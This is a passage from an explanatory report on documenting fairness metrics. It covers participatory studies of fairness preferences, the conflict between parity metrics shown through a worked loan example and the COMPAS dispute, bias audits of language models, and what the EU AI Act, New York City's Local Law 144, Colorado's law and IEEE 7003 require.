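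The 26 participants in the analysis selected about six features each on average, and together they chose every feature except the amount of credit. They produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. Only six participants used one metric throughout, which Luo and colleagues describe as common practice among experts. The other 20 used two to four. Counterfactual fairness appeared in 31 pairs, custom definitions in 28, equal opportunity in 20 and demographic parity in none.

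Participants had reasons for switching. Six applied counterfactual fairness to the telephone number and five applied it to age, often because they thought such facts should not influence a credit rating. Five chose equalised odds for foreign workers, often because they wanted equal treatment both for people with good credit and for people without it. Most of the custom definitions combined existing metrics. The software could not calculate them, so participants never saw how the model scored on their own definitions.

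Participants were also strict, accepting average deviations of roughly 3% to 6% from a perfect score for the most common pairs, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. But a bank should not copy these figures directly into a sheet as pass marks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that 5% means different things for different metrics, and nobody asked participants to accept more expensive loans or more refusals in exchange for stricter limits.

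The researchers left four of the 30 participants out of the analysis because these four judged fairness by whether the model used information relevant to repaying a loan, while the study was about whether the model's results were fair. Excluding them kept the analysis coherent but also removed their values from the record.

A later study had room for such views. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, published in February 2026, asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before introducing any metrics. Participants then turned their answers into criteria that software could test, with help from a researcher where the tool fell short. They created 47:

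| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Used an existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Combined existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| Created a new metric for the model's results | 6 | 5 |
| Set a rule for how the model uses information | 18 | 12 |

Thirty-two of the 47 criteria were self-defined, meaning participants did more than pick a metric from the list, but many drew on familiar ideas. Eight combined metrics the researchers had supplied. Three used the false negative rate, a standard measure. Ten excluded certain features from training, which resembles the established approach of fairness through unawareness.

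The participants were more original in deciding whom to protect. Thirteen of the 18 included characteristics that the law does not protect. Some wanted to protect people with more than two dependants, and one compared unskilled workers with everyone else. Another redefined the protected ages as under 25 and over 65. Five participants drew on their own disadvantages, including one who reported an earlier rejection for being an immigrant, but 13 tried to imagine the biases other people might face.

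Two participants also combined demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, so the absence of demographic parity from the 128 pairs is weak evidence that the public rejects it. People may want equal approval rates as one condition among several without wanting to rely on them alone.

A participant's wishes can also conflict. One person asked why gender data should be collected if the model was going to exclude it, then acknowledged that there might be statistical reasons to do so. Without that exception, the bank could not calculate separate approval rates for women and men. A sheet that recorded only the main preference would misrepresent what this person wanted.

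Across the three credit studies, participants' answers depended on what the researchers allowed them to say. Participants who were offered eight outcome metrics chose from those, while two-thirds of those who could start from their own words and make rules about the process did so. The studies differed in other ways, so the change in format may not explain all of this, but a sheet should state what options people had as well as what they chose.

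### Metrics from creators and dating-app users

Preferences are easier to interpret in lending, where the good outcome is obvious, than on recommendation platforms, where people disagree about whether they want more of what the system distributes. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four online focus groups with 13 "providers", the people whose posts or profiles a platform recommends to others. Six made content for sites such as Instagram and seven used dating apps. The participants described unfair experiences, turned these into goals and definitions, and designed metrics with data requirements and a pass mark.

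Creators mostly complained that too few people saw their work. One proposed that average exposure should differ by no more than 5% between demographic groups. Two others wanted to measure whether small accounts get less exposure than large ones. Dating-app users often had the opposite problem, because the apps showed their profiles to people they had asked to avoid. One woman who wanted to meet women kept receiving likes from men, and designed a metric that counts how many incompatible profiles a user sees. An exposure metric that scores more views as better would suit many of the creators, but it would also score some of the exposure these users complained about as an improvement.

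Some participants' preferences were incompatible. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which she regarded as theft from artists. Another member of her group made AI-generated art and thought a ban would be unfair to him. No exposure metric could satisfy both, and averaging their preferences would make little sense.

Participants also saw how a platform could misuse their metrics. One feared that developers would treat a good score as the final step and stop listening to complaints that numbers don't capture. Another pointed out that a platform could reach its target by becoming so hostile to a minority that its members left, because there would then be no unfairness to measure. In a 90-minute session, this dating-app user had identified a failure that belongs in a sheet's entry on limits.

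### Objections and replies

The evidence for consulting people in these ways is thin. The four studies analysed 75 participants at most. Three of the studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, and all three use one old credit dataset, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The participants were also not typical borrowers. In *I think this is fair*, 29 of the 30 recruits had a university degree and only 14 had ever applied for a loan. Most participants in *Recommend Me?* were White and female, and Smith and colleagues warn that the group probably missed kinds of unfairness that other people experience.

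The usual defense of small qualitative studies is that they look for reasons, and a reason can be worth recording even if only one person gives it. This defense works for a provenance sheet as long as the author doesn't turn the reasons into percentages. An honest entry would say "Two of our eight interviewees objected to comparing people by income" rather than "25% of customers object."

Preferences also change. In *I think this is fair*, ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities during the session. Most of the changes were small, typically moving one feature up or down near the top of the list, and Luo and colleagues connect them with participants' deeper engagement in the task. If so, the later answers are better because participants had learned more by then. Either way, the entry needs a date, a note of what people had seen before they answered, and a plan to ask again. Yurrita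 and colleagues similarly want teams to revisit priorities as part of a wider evaluation process.

Many affected people will never take part, and those who never applied for a loan because they expected a refusal are especially hard to find. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues suggest moving the individual sessions online and choosing representatives for the negotiation, which becomes unwieldy in large groups. Some participants in *Recommend Me?* suggested who should design metrics, including people who have used the apps and researchers who study marginalised groups. But representatives may misjudge the people they speak for, so a milder version of the guessing problem remains. A sheet can at least name the missing groups. Naming them doesn't show what they value, but it gives readers a reason to distrust the rest of the entry.

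Deciding how to combine the answers is harder. *EARN Fairness* discusses a points system for teams that cannot agree, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity comes first with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. But if only first choices count, counterfactual fairness beats consistency by six to five. With the same preferences, second place depends on the scoring rule, which none of the participants chose. Choosing that rule is another value judgement, so the sheet should name the rule and the person who picked it.

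Sometimes it may be right to give a preference little weight. Smith and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argue that dating apps may have a duty to disregard some stated preferences, because these can reflect and amplify discrimination. Yet several of their own participants felt unsafe or insulted when apps ignored their settings, including a South Asian man who received a racist message from someone outside his preferences. Honoring stated preferences can therefore help one user exclude people by race and protect another from abuse. Adopting the most popular choices doesn't resolve this conflict because, as Luo and colleagues warn in *I think this is fair*, it offers no protection against biases that most people share.

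Recording a preference also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. None of the four studies changed a system that makes real decisions. A bank could hold excellent sessions, write up every disagreement and still keep its original metric for commercial reasons. The best available answer is to include the bank's response in the entry, which would let readers compare what people asked for with what they got but would not oblige the bank to do anything.

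### A model entry

The following entry is for the bank's metric, the difference between the approval rates of women and men who apply for a personal loan. The consultation and its results are invented.

| Entry | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Who chose the metric | The credit-risk team, in January 2026, before it had consulted anyone. It wanted women and men to have equal access to credit. |
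| Whom we asked | 24 people, in April 2026: 12 current borrowers, 8 applicants we had refused in the past year and 4 advisers from a debt charity. Each had an individual session and then joined a group discussion. |
| What they could choose | Any of eight metrics, a metric of their own, or a rule about which information the model may use. They saw last year's approval rates but not the default rates. |
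| Whom we did not ask | People who have never applied to us, including those who expected a refusal. People who do not speak English. We invited applicants over 65, but none came. |
| What they agreed about | A woman and a man with the same financial record should get the same decision. |
| What they disagreed about | Nine borrowers wanted us to compare only applicants with similar incomes. Six refused applicants objected that women here earn less for similar work, so this comparison would hide a disadvantage. All four advisers thought unaffordable loans did more harm than refusals. Two borrowers changed sides during the discussion. |
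| What we did with the answers | We kept the metric and did not adjust for income, for the reason the refused applicants gave. We rejected the advisers' request to count defaults in the score, because we monitor affordability separately. The head of credit risk made both decisions. No participant had a vote. |
| Values the metric omits | Protection from debts that people cannot repay, which the advisers raised. The chance to challenge a refusal, which five refused applicants raised. Equal treatment of individuals with the same record, which everyone supported. |
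| Next review | April 2027, with new participants. We will recruit through community groups to reach people who have never applied. |

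## How does documentation help when a model passes one metric and fails another?

Suppose a bank uses one model to decide on loans for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 600 people would repay, and in group B, 300 would. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 240 |
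| Would repay, refused | 120 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 140 |
| Would default, refused | 320 | 560 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly. It fails demographic parity because the ratio of the approval rates is 0.68, below the four-fifths threshold, and it fails predictive parity because 14% of group A's borrowers default, against 37% of group B's. The bank can truthfully say that its model is equally accurate for both groups, because it makes the right decision for 800 people in each. A campaigner can reply, just as truthfully, that group B gets about a third fewer loans, and a debt charity can add that group B's borrowers default at more than twice the rate of group A's.

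### Why unequal base rates force the conflict

The gap in approvals follows from the base rates, 60% and 30%. A group's approval rate is

approval rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × base rate

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For group A this gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56, and for group B it gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap disappears only when their base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR. In the latter case the model approves people who would repay no more often than people who would default, so it is useless to the bank.

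Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a similar equation for predictive parity. Write p for the base rate and PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The equation comes from writing the ratio of bad loans to good loans in two ways. In a group of n people, the model approves FPR × (1 − p) × n bad loans and TPR × p × n good ones. The ratio of bad to good is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives the equation. The right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 for group A and 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8 for group B, and both come to 0.2.

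If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, the equation can't give them the same TPR and the same FPR, unless the model makes no bad loans or no good ones. Chouldechova lists three ways to compromise, which look like this for the bank:

- Keep PPV and FPR equal, and let TPR differ. This is impossible at group A's PPV of 86%. Group B's 140 bad loans would need 840 good ones to match, and only 300 people in group B would repay.
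- Keep PPV and TPR equal, and let FPR differ. The bank would have to cut group B's bad loans from 140 to 40, which takes a model much better at spotting defaulters in that group. Alternatively, it could make 200 more bad loans in group A. That would also equalise PPV, and it would do nothing for group B.
- Keep TPR and FPR equal, and let PPV differ. This is what the bank's model does now.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give each person a probability. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every case perfectly. Calibration within groups requires that, of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires that people who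 would repay have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who would default.

The proof needs little more than averages. In a calibrated model, a group's scores average out at its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of the people who would repay and x the average score of those who would default. Then p = yp + x(1 − p), which rearranges to

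x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is a perfect model, where x is 0, y is 1 and the fraction on the left is undefined.

The bank's figures show the conflict. Suppose it scored each applicant by the repayment rate of people in the same group who got the same decision. Approved applicants would score 0.86 in group A and 0.63 in group B. These scores are calibrated, but people who would repay average 0.74 in group A and only 0.52 in group B.

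Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Neither theorem depends on where the scores come from, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not avoid the problem.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica journalists Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. The table combines their results with the base rates that Chouldechova calculated from the same data. "Positive" here means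 a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the finding of racial bias outright in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. It defended the tool on predictive parity (the second row), which COMPAS roughly satisfies. ProPublica accepted that the tool was right about equally often for both races, but based its case on the last two rows. It answered that things look very different to defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals."

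Both sides could be right about the metrics in their own rows of the table. Putting the first two rows and the last into Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what the journalists reported. Because the base rates differed, a tool that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

The tool's error rates didn't have to be this unequal, though. Chouldechova found that even a small departure from predictive parity would have allowed a wide range of other error rates, and she thought giving up predictive parity might be the best compromise in some cases. One alternative, equalising false positive rates while keeping predictive values equal, would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend.

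Other explanations don't fully account for the gap in false positives. Critics said the journalists' threshold for "higher risk", scores above 4, was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for black defendants than for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72. If a court jailed everyone above the cut-off and released everyone else, black defendants who would not have reoffended would be nearly twice as likely to go to jail as white ones.

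Both sides' arguments rest on weak outcome data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error inflated the two-year reoffending rate in the journalists' dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it undermines the figures in Northpointe's defence more than the journalists' main finding. The base rates in the table are probably too high for the same reason. The data also miss the many offenders whom police never identify, and reprocessing cannot fix that. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every row of the table could be misleading.

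In a law review article on the dispute, Hamilton treats the choices of error rate and accuracy measure as strategies of argument. That seems right, because each side led with the metric that supported its conclusion and left readers to work out that the two metrics had different denominators.

### Three sheets for one model

The following sheets describe the bank's model by each of the three metrics. The people who asked for each metric are invented.

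| Entry | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | A community group | The credit-risk team | The finance director |
| Question | Do applicants from both groups have the same chance of a loan? | Do people who would repay have the same chance in both groups, and do people who would default? | Are approved applicants from both groups equally likely to repay? |
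| Score | 56% and 38%, a ratio of 0.68: fails | 80% and 80%; 20% and 20%: passes | 86% and 63%: fails |
| Records needed | Applications and decisions | Repayment by everyone, which the bank has to estimate for people it refused | Repayment by borrowers |
| Limits | The score stays the same if the bank swaps good borrowers for bad ones | The score is only as good as that estimate | The score leaves out everyone the bank refused, including 180 people who would have repaid |
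| Normative assumption | Both groups deserve equal access to credit | People who would behave alike deserve the same chance | An approval should mean the same risk in both groups |
| Values omitted | Protection from unaffordable debt | Redress for whatever makes group B less able to repay | Access for creditworthy people the bank refuses |

A reader who compares the sheets can see that the bank, the campaigner and the debt charity do not contradict one another, because each score measures something different about different people. The row on records also shows that some scores are more reliable than others. The bank can count its approvals and defaults, but its one passing result depends on a guess about 1,060 people who never had a loan.

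The sheets also show that telling the bank's engineers to remove the bias is not enough, because the two metrics call for opposite changes in lending to group B. To bring group B up to a 56% approval rate, the bank would have to approve 180 more people. Only 60 of those it refused would repay, so at least 120 of the new borrowers would default. To bring group B's repayment rate up to 86%, the bank would have to make fewer bad loans to the group, which in practice probably means fewer loans.

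None of this settles which question should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to make any recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter for policy analysts by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, offers a rule of thumb based on which mistake is worse. False positives matter most when a decision is punitive, such as jailing someone, because they include the wrong person, while false negatives matter most when it is assistive, such as giving a family food aid, because they leave someone out.

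Even within the punitive case, the choice of denominator can change whether a system looks fair. Rodolfa and colleagues imagine two groups that are equal on two measures: in each, 1% of all members are wrongly in jail and 10% of the prisoners are innocent. The first group has 1,000 members, only ten of whom are innocent, and all ten are in jail. The second has 3,000 members, of whom 2,730 are innocent, and 30 of those are in jail. An innocent person's chance of wrongful imprisonment is therefore 100% in the first group and 1.1% in the second. Rodolfa and colleagues admit that the example is exaggerated, but a report with only the first two measures would have made this system look fair.

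The rule of thumb helps less with loans. A loan helps someone who can repay it and may ruin someone who can't, so both kinds of mistake harm applicants. The effect of a mistake also depends on how the score is used. A false positive would be a burden if a court used the high risk score to keep a defendant in jail, but might be a benefit if a probation service used it to offer extra support. A sheet for a risk score therefore has to name the decision it covers, so that people can at least argue about the right question and record their answer under "disagreement handling".

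### One language model, four kinds of prompt

The verdict on a language model can change even when the metric stays the same. Vladimirova and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model documented in one of their sample Fairness Cards. They asked it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women who worked as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers. Each prompt asked for a description of a job applicant, a short story, a summary of a workplace incident or a personnel memo. They used five wordings for each prompt, two randomness settings and five repeats, which produced 3,200 responses.

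The metric was the share of responses containing at least one of 12 words associated with stereotypes, such as "submissive", "traditional", "quiet" and "radical". The team's rule was to raise an alarm if the share for any group exceeded 5%.

| Group | Job applicant | Story | Workplace incident | Personnel memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
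| Christian women | 3.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

All four groups exceeded the threshold in the stories, and none did in the memos. Two auditors could therefore apply the rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions if one used only stories and the other used only memos. The group that fared worst also depended on the type of text. It was Christian men in the job descriptions and Muslim men in the others.

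The paper is less reliable on the pooled results for all four families. A figure caption states that every pooled gap between groups is at or below the 5% line, but it also gives the largest gap as six percentage points. The detailed results show two gaps above five points: 6.0 for the use of titles such as "Mr" and 5.1 for stereotype words. Another passage gives Muslim women a rate of 6.5% in the memos, which would have triggered the alarm, while the full results give 1.0%. The full results agree with the completed card, and if they are right, the main contrast between stories and memos holds.

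The contrast is also too large to be chance. Each figure in the table comes from 200 responses, so the alarm goes off at the eleventh response with a listed word. The worst result is 46 responses for stories and 8 for memos. The job descriptions are closer to the threshold, with 13 responses for the worst group. When the team repeated a smaller set of prompts with different random seeds, the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%, so chance could decide whether a result near the threshold passes.

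It is less clear that the stories contain more stereotyping. They were longer than the other texts, and a character may be quiet or emotional for reasons unrelated to religion or sex. Vladimirova and colleagues attribute the differences to what each kind of prompt asks for, not to the model's fairness. They chose a word list because anyone can check it, but they acknowledge that it can't detect implied stereotypes. The metric's sheet should include those limits and the prompts.

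The gap between groups would also hide part of the problem. In the stories, the highest and lowest rates differ by 9.5 points, but the gap would have been zero if the model had used stereotype words in 23% of its stories about every group. An auditor who compares groups and one who looks at the worst group would then disagree about the same responses.

The team ran a second test on a commercial model from Mistral, asking whether Philippe or Elena was the manager and which was the assistant. With one clue about their hobbies and low randomness, the model chose Elena in 50% of responses and Philippe in 26%. With higher randomness, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. The researchers describe this as a flipped verdict. But each condition had only 50 responses, so Philippe led by a single response, and it is safer to conclude that Elena's lead disappeared.

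### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Changing the definition of fairness can affect a language model's score more than changing the prompt. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as unfair. A model can get a perfect score on such a test by ignoring group membership. Wang and colleagues argue that some differences matter. For example, American law has required men, but not women, to register for military service. A shop that bans headwear may turn away an applicant for wearing a baseball cap, but it generally has to accommodate a hijab.

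They wrote eight new tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half the questions the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. The team calculated two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

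The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which did best on popular older tests, scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on those but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would score about one third. Stronger models tended to have better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness and sometimes caused factual errors. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after being told to be fair.

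Four of the eight tests cover facts, such as the law or employment statistics. The other four depend on values, and low scores on them are harder to interpret. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of management analysts who are black, white or neither. The answer marked correct is "black", because black Americans are underrepresented in that job. Someone who understood the statistics but opposed affirmative action would choose "neither" and be marked wrong. A model's low score could reflect a different view of fairness rather than a failure to detect the difference in representation.

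Wang and colleagues want any test based on values to state those values so that others can contest them, and they explain their own. For a test adapted from an older benchmark, the stated value is that an assumption is more harmful if it matches a stereotype. They advise people to choose the tests that suit their purpose and not to average across them. They also note that at least half the suite is specific to the United States. A provenance sheet would contain much of this information. A similar sheet for the older tests would have shown that a score near 1.0 meant the model treats groups identically, which many people would not assume from the word "fair".

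Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest another explanation for the low scores, which is that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. To test this, they had each model first decide whether group membership was relevant to a question and then choose an answer. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and the four tests based on values.

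The improvement looks different when the other half of the questions is included. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures for equal treatment are calculated here from the paper's overall accuracy.

| Test | Correct when a distinction is called for: one step, then two | Correct when equal treatment is called for: one step, then two |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17%, 42% | 97%, 96% |
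| Offensive phrases | 27%, 44% | 92%, 94% |
| Affirmative action | 77%, 90% | 44%, 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40%, 56% | 96%, 65% |

On the tests about harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, the two-step method helped with almost no downside. On the affirmative action questions, it mostly made the model favour one group more often, whether or not the question called for it. In the first step, the model judged group membership relevant in 97% of these questions, although it was relevant in only 50%. One metric rose from 77% to 90% while overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, so a reader who saw only the rise would wrongly think the model had become better at judging these cases.

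Zhang and colleagues report this weakness, mainly in an appendix. Their experiment also limited models to a one-word answer with no written reasoning, so the results may understate what the same models could do if they were allowed to reason in writing. The experiment supports the idea that the models already had some of the ability, at least on the tests where both columns held up.

### Choosing metrics before seeing the scores

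Anyone with several genuine scores to choose from can publish the most flattering one. In the Qwen audit, nine of the 16 combinations of group and prompt were below the alarm line, so a developer could have reported any of those nine without fabricating anything. The bank could report only equalised odds. Vladimirova and colleagues point out that such selection can also be unintentional. An evaluator may check the prompts for faults after a bad result but see no reason to do so after a good one.

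A reason written after the results are known offers little protection, so the usual advice is that developers should choose their metrics, and decide which takes priority, before they see the results. Fairness Cards partly address this with their rule on pass marks. Their designers also recommend using the same prompts across versions of a model and always reporting the worst group's result.

For the bank, a statement dated before the test might read:

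- We will report approval rates, true and false positive rates, and repayment rates for both groups, whatever they turn out to be.
- Our main metric is the true positive rate, which must not differ between groups by more than 5 percentage points. We chose it because wrongly refusing creditworthy people is the failure our customers complain about most.
- No more than 25% of approved applicants in either group may default. If the two rules conflict, this one takes priority, because a default can harm a borrower for years.
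- The head of credit risk approved these rules after consulting applicants and debt advisers.

The bank's model would pass the rule on true positive rates but fail the rule on defaults, because 37% of group B's borrowers default. The bank could not launch the model without publicly breaking its own rules.

Fixing the rules early stops the bank from choosing a metric because of a lucky result, but the bank can still choose one based on what it already knows. It has lent to both groups for years and knows roughly what their base rates are. It can use Chouldechova's equation to predict, before any test, that a model with equal error rates will fail predictive parity. It could then commit to the metric it expects to pass. The bank would need to record in the statement what it knew at the time, and outsiders would need a say in the choice.

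In the experience of Rodolfa and colleagues, people struggle to agree on a definition of fairness in the abstract, and showing them preliminary results helps. They describe a menu of possible models. In the most accurate model, 75% of selections are correct, but the rate of wrong selections is 1.3 times higher for one group than for the other. A model with 73% correct selections lowers that ratio to 1.2, one with 70% lowers it to 1.1, and one with 64% makes the rates equal. Most people would find it easier to choose from that list than to say in advance how much accuracy they would give up for equality.

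The two approaches are compatible if the bank uses different data for each. It could show last year's results to applicants, advisers and managers, let them debate the options, and record what they decide. It would then test the model on this year's applications, which nobody had seen when they chose the rules. Neither Rodolfa and colleagues nor Vladimirova and colleagues tested whether such a procedure leads to more honest reporting.

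A fixed list can also leave out a harm that nobody expected. If the bank discovered after the test that its model refused almost every applicant over 65, it should report that result even though age was not on the list. It should mark the result as a later addition, so that readers can tell which comparisons the bank planned and which it made after seeing the data.

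## Who writes such documentation, and what do laws and standards require?

A bank that commits to its metrics in advance, or explains whose values they reflect, mostly does more than the law requires. The European Union's AI Act calls for some reasoning about metrics, but its rules for credit and hiring systems do not apply until December 2027. New York City prescribes a metric for hiring tools and does not require employers to justify it. Colorado's 2024 law leaves the choice of metric to companies. A voluntary standard, IEEE 7003-2024, comes closest to calling for a record of values, though only indirectly.

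### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, has to compile a technical file. A bank that built its own credit model would be the provider. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, an online copy of the Act's list of contents for this file, included these entries in May 2026:

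- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed;
- a description of how appropriate the performance metrics are for the system;
- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, including assumptions about the people the system will assess;
- what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's technical requirements;
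- the system's accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable sources of discrimination.

The bank would therefore have to name its approval ratio and probably defend it, but it is unclear in how much detail. The entry on appropriateness covers "performance metrics", which a provider could read as accuracy alone. Such a provider might explain at length how it measured accuracy without explaining why it tested for discrimination with approval rates instead of true positive rates. The entry on design choices is broad enough to include that decision but does not mention it.

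None of the entries covers who chose a metric, whom they consulted or who objected. The person who signs a test report is responsible for the test but may have had no say in the metric. A bank could write that it compares approval rates because other lenders do, which gives a reason for the choice without disclosing the values behind it. The file is meant for regulators and the bodies that assess systems, so an applicant the bank refused would not see it.

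These duties have not yet taken effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Union set these later dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

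The missing standards matter because a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until those appear, each provider has to decide for itself how to explain adequately why a metric is appropriate.

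The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union's amendment extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other systems. This makes the lack of such data, a common gap in fairness documents, harder to excuse. A lender's sheet that reads "The bank holds no data on ethnicity" would be more informative if it added whether the bank had considered collecting any.

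### New York, Colorado and the IEEE standard

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people. Since July 2023 they have had to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules also specify the metric, called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

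The denominator is always the highest rate, as under the four-fifths rule. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law still applies.

The version for scores can miss a large disparity. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 275 men and 225 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 45% divided by 55%, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 50 candidates, and 35 of them are men, then 7% of men and 3% of women get an interview. That is a ratio of 0.43, which the published audit would not show.

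Employers have no reason to explain the metric because the city chose it. In doing so, the city made the value judgement that what matters is each group's share of favourable results. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, object that a tool can pass such an audit while other forms of discrimination continue.

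Few audits reach the public. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research by Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5% of the employers they checked had posted a report. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Another analysis, of 116 audits, found missing demographic data and opaque methods. The law places no duties on the vendors that make the tools, and they can cite trade secrets and decline to take part in audits.

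Colorado passed its AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In the version that Sharma and Molamohammadi analysed, both developers and users of high-risk systems must document impact assessments, take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering discriminatory outcomes. The law does not define a standard of fairness or name a metric, so a company could choose its own metric without having to justify it. The June date has passed, but the duties may not apply in this form now, so companies should check the current statute.

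IEEE 7003-2024 is a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its main document is the "bias profile", a running record of how a team identified, assessed and tried to reduce bias over a system's life. The standard also has teams identify early on who influences the system and who is affected by it. A bias profile could therefore contain most of the information in a provenance sheet. But a list of affected groups does not show who decided what counted as unacceptable bias, and a team could keep a thorough profile without consulting any of those groups.

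| | A metric | A reason for the metric | The values behind it | Who writes it, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical file | Yes, of the provider's choosing | Yes for performance metrics; less clearly for fairness metrics | No | The provider, for regulators; from December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, the impact ratio | No | No | An independent auditor, for the employer, which publishes a summary |
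| Colorado, 2024 law | Left to the company | No | No | Developers and users of the system |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Left to the team | Partly, in the record of decisions | Partly, in the record of stakeholders | The development team; voluntary |

### What developers write down

These rules assume that someone at the company can explain where a metric came from. Interviews with people who build AI systems suggest this is often difficult.

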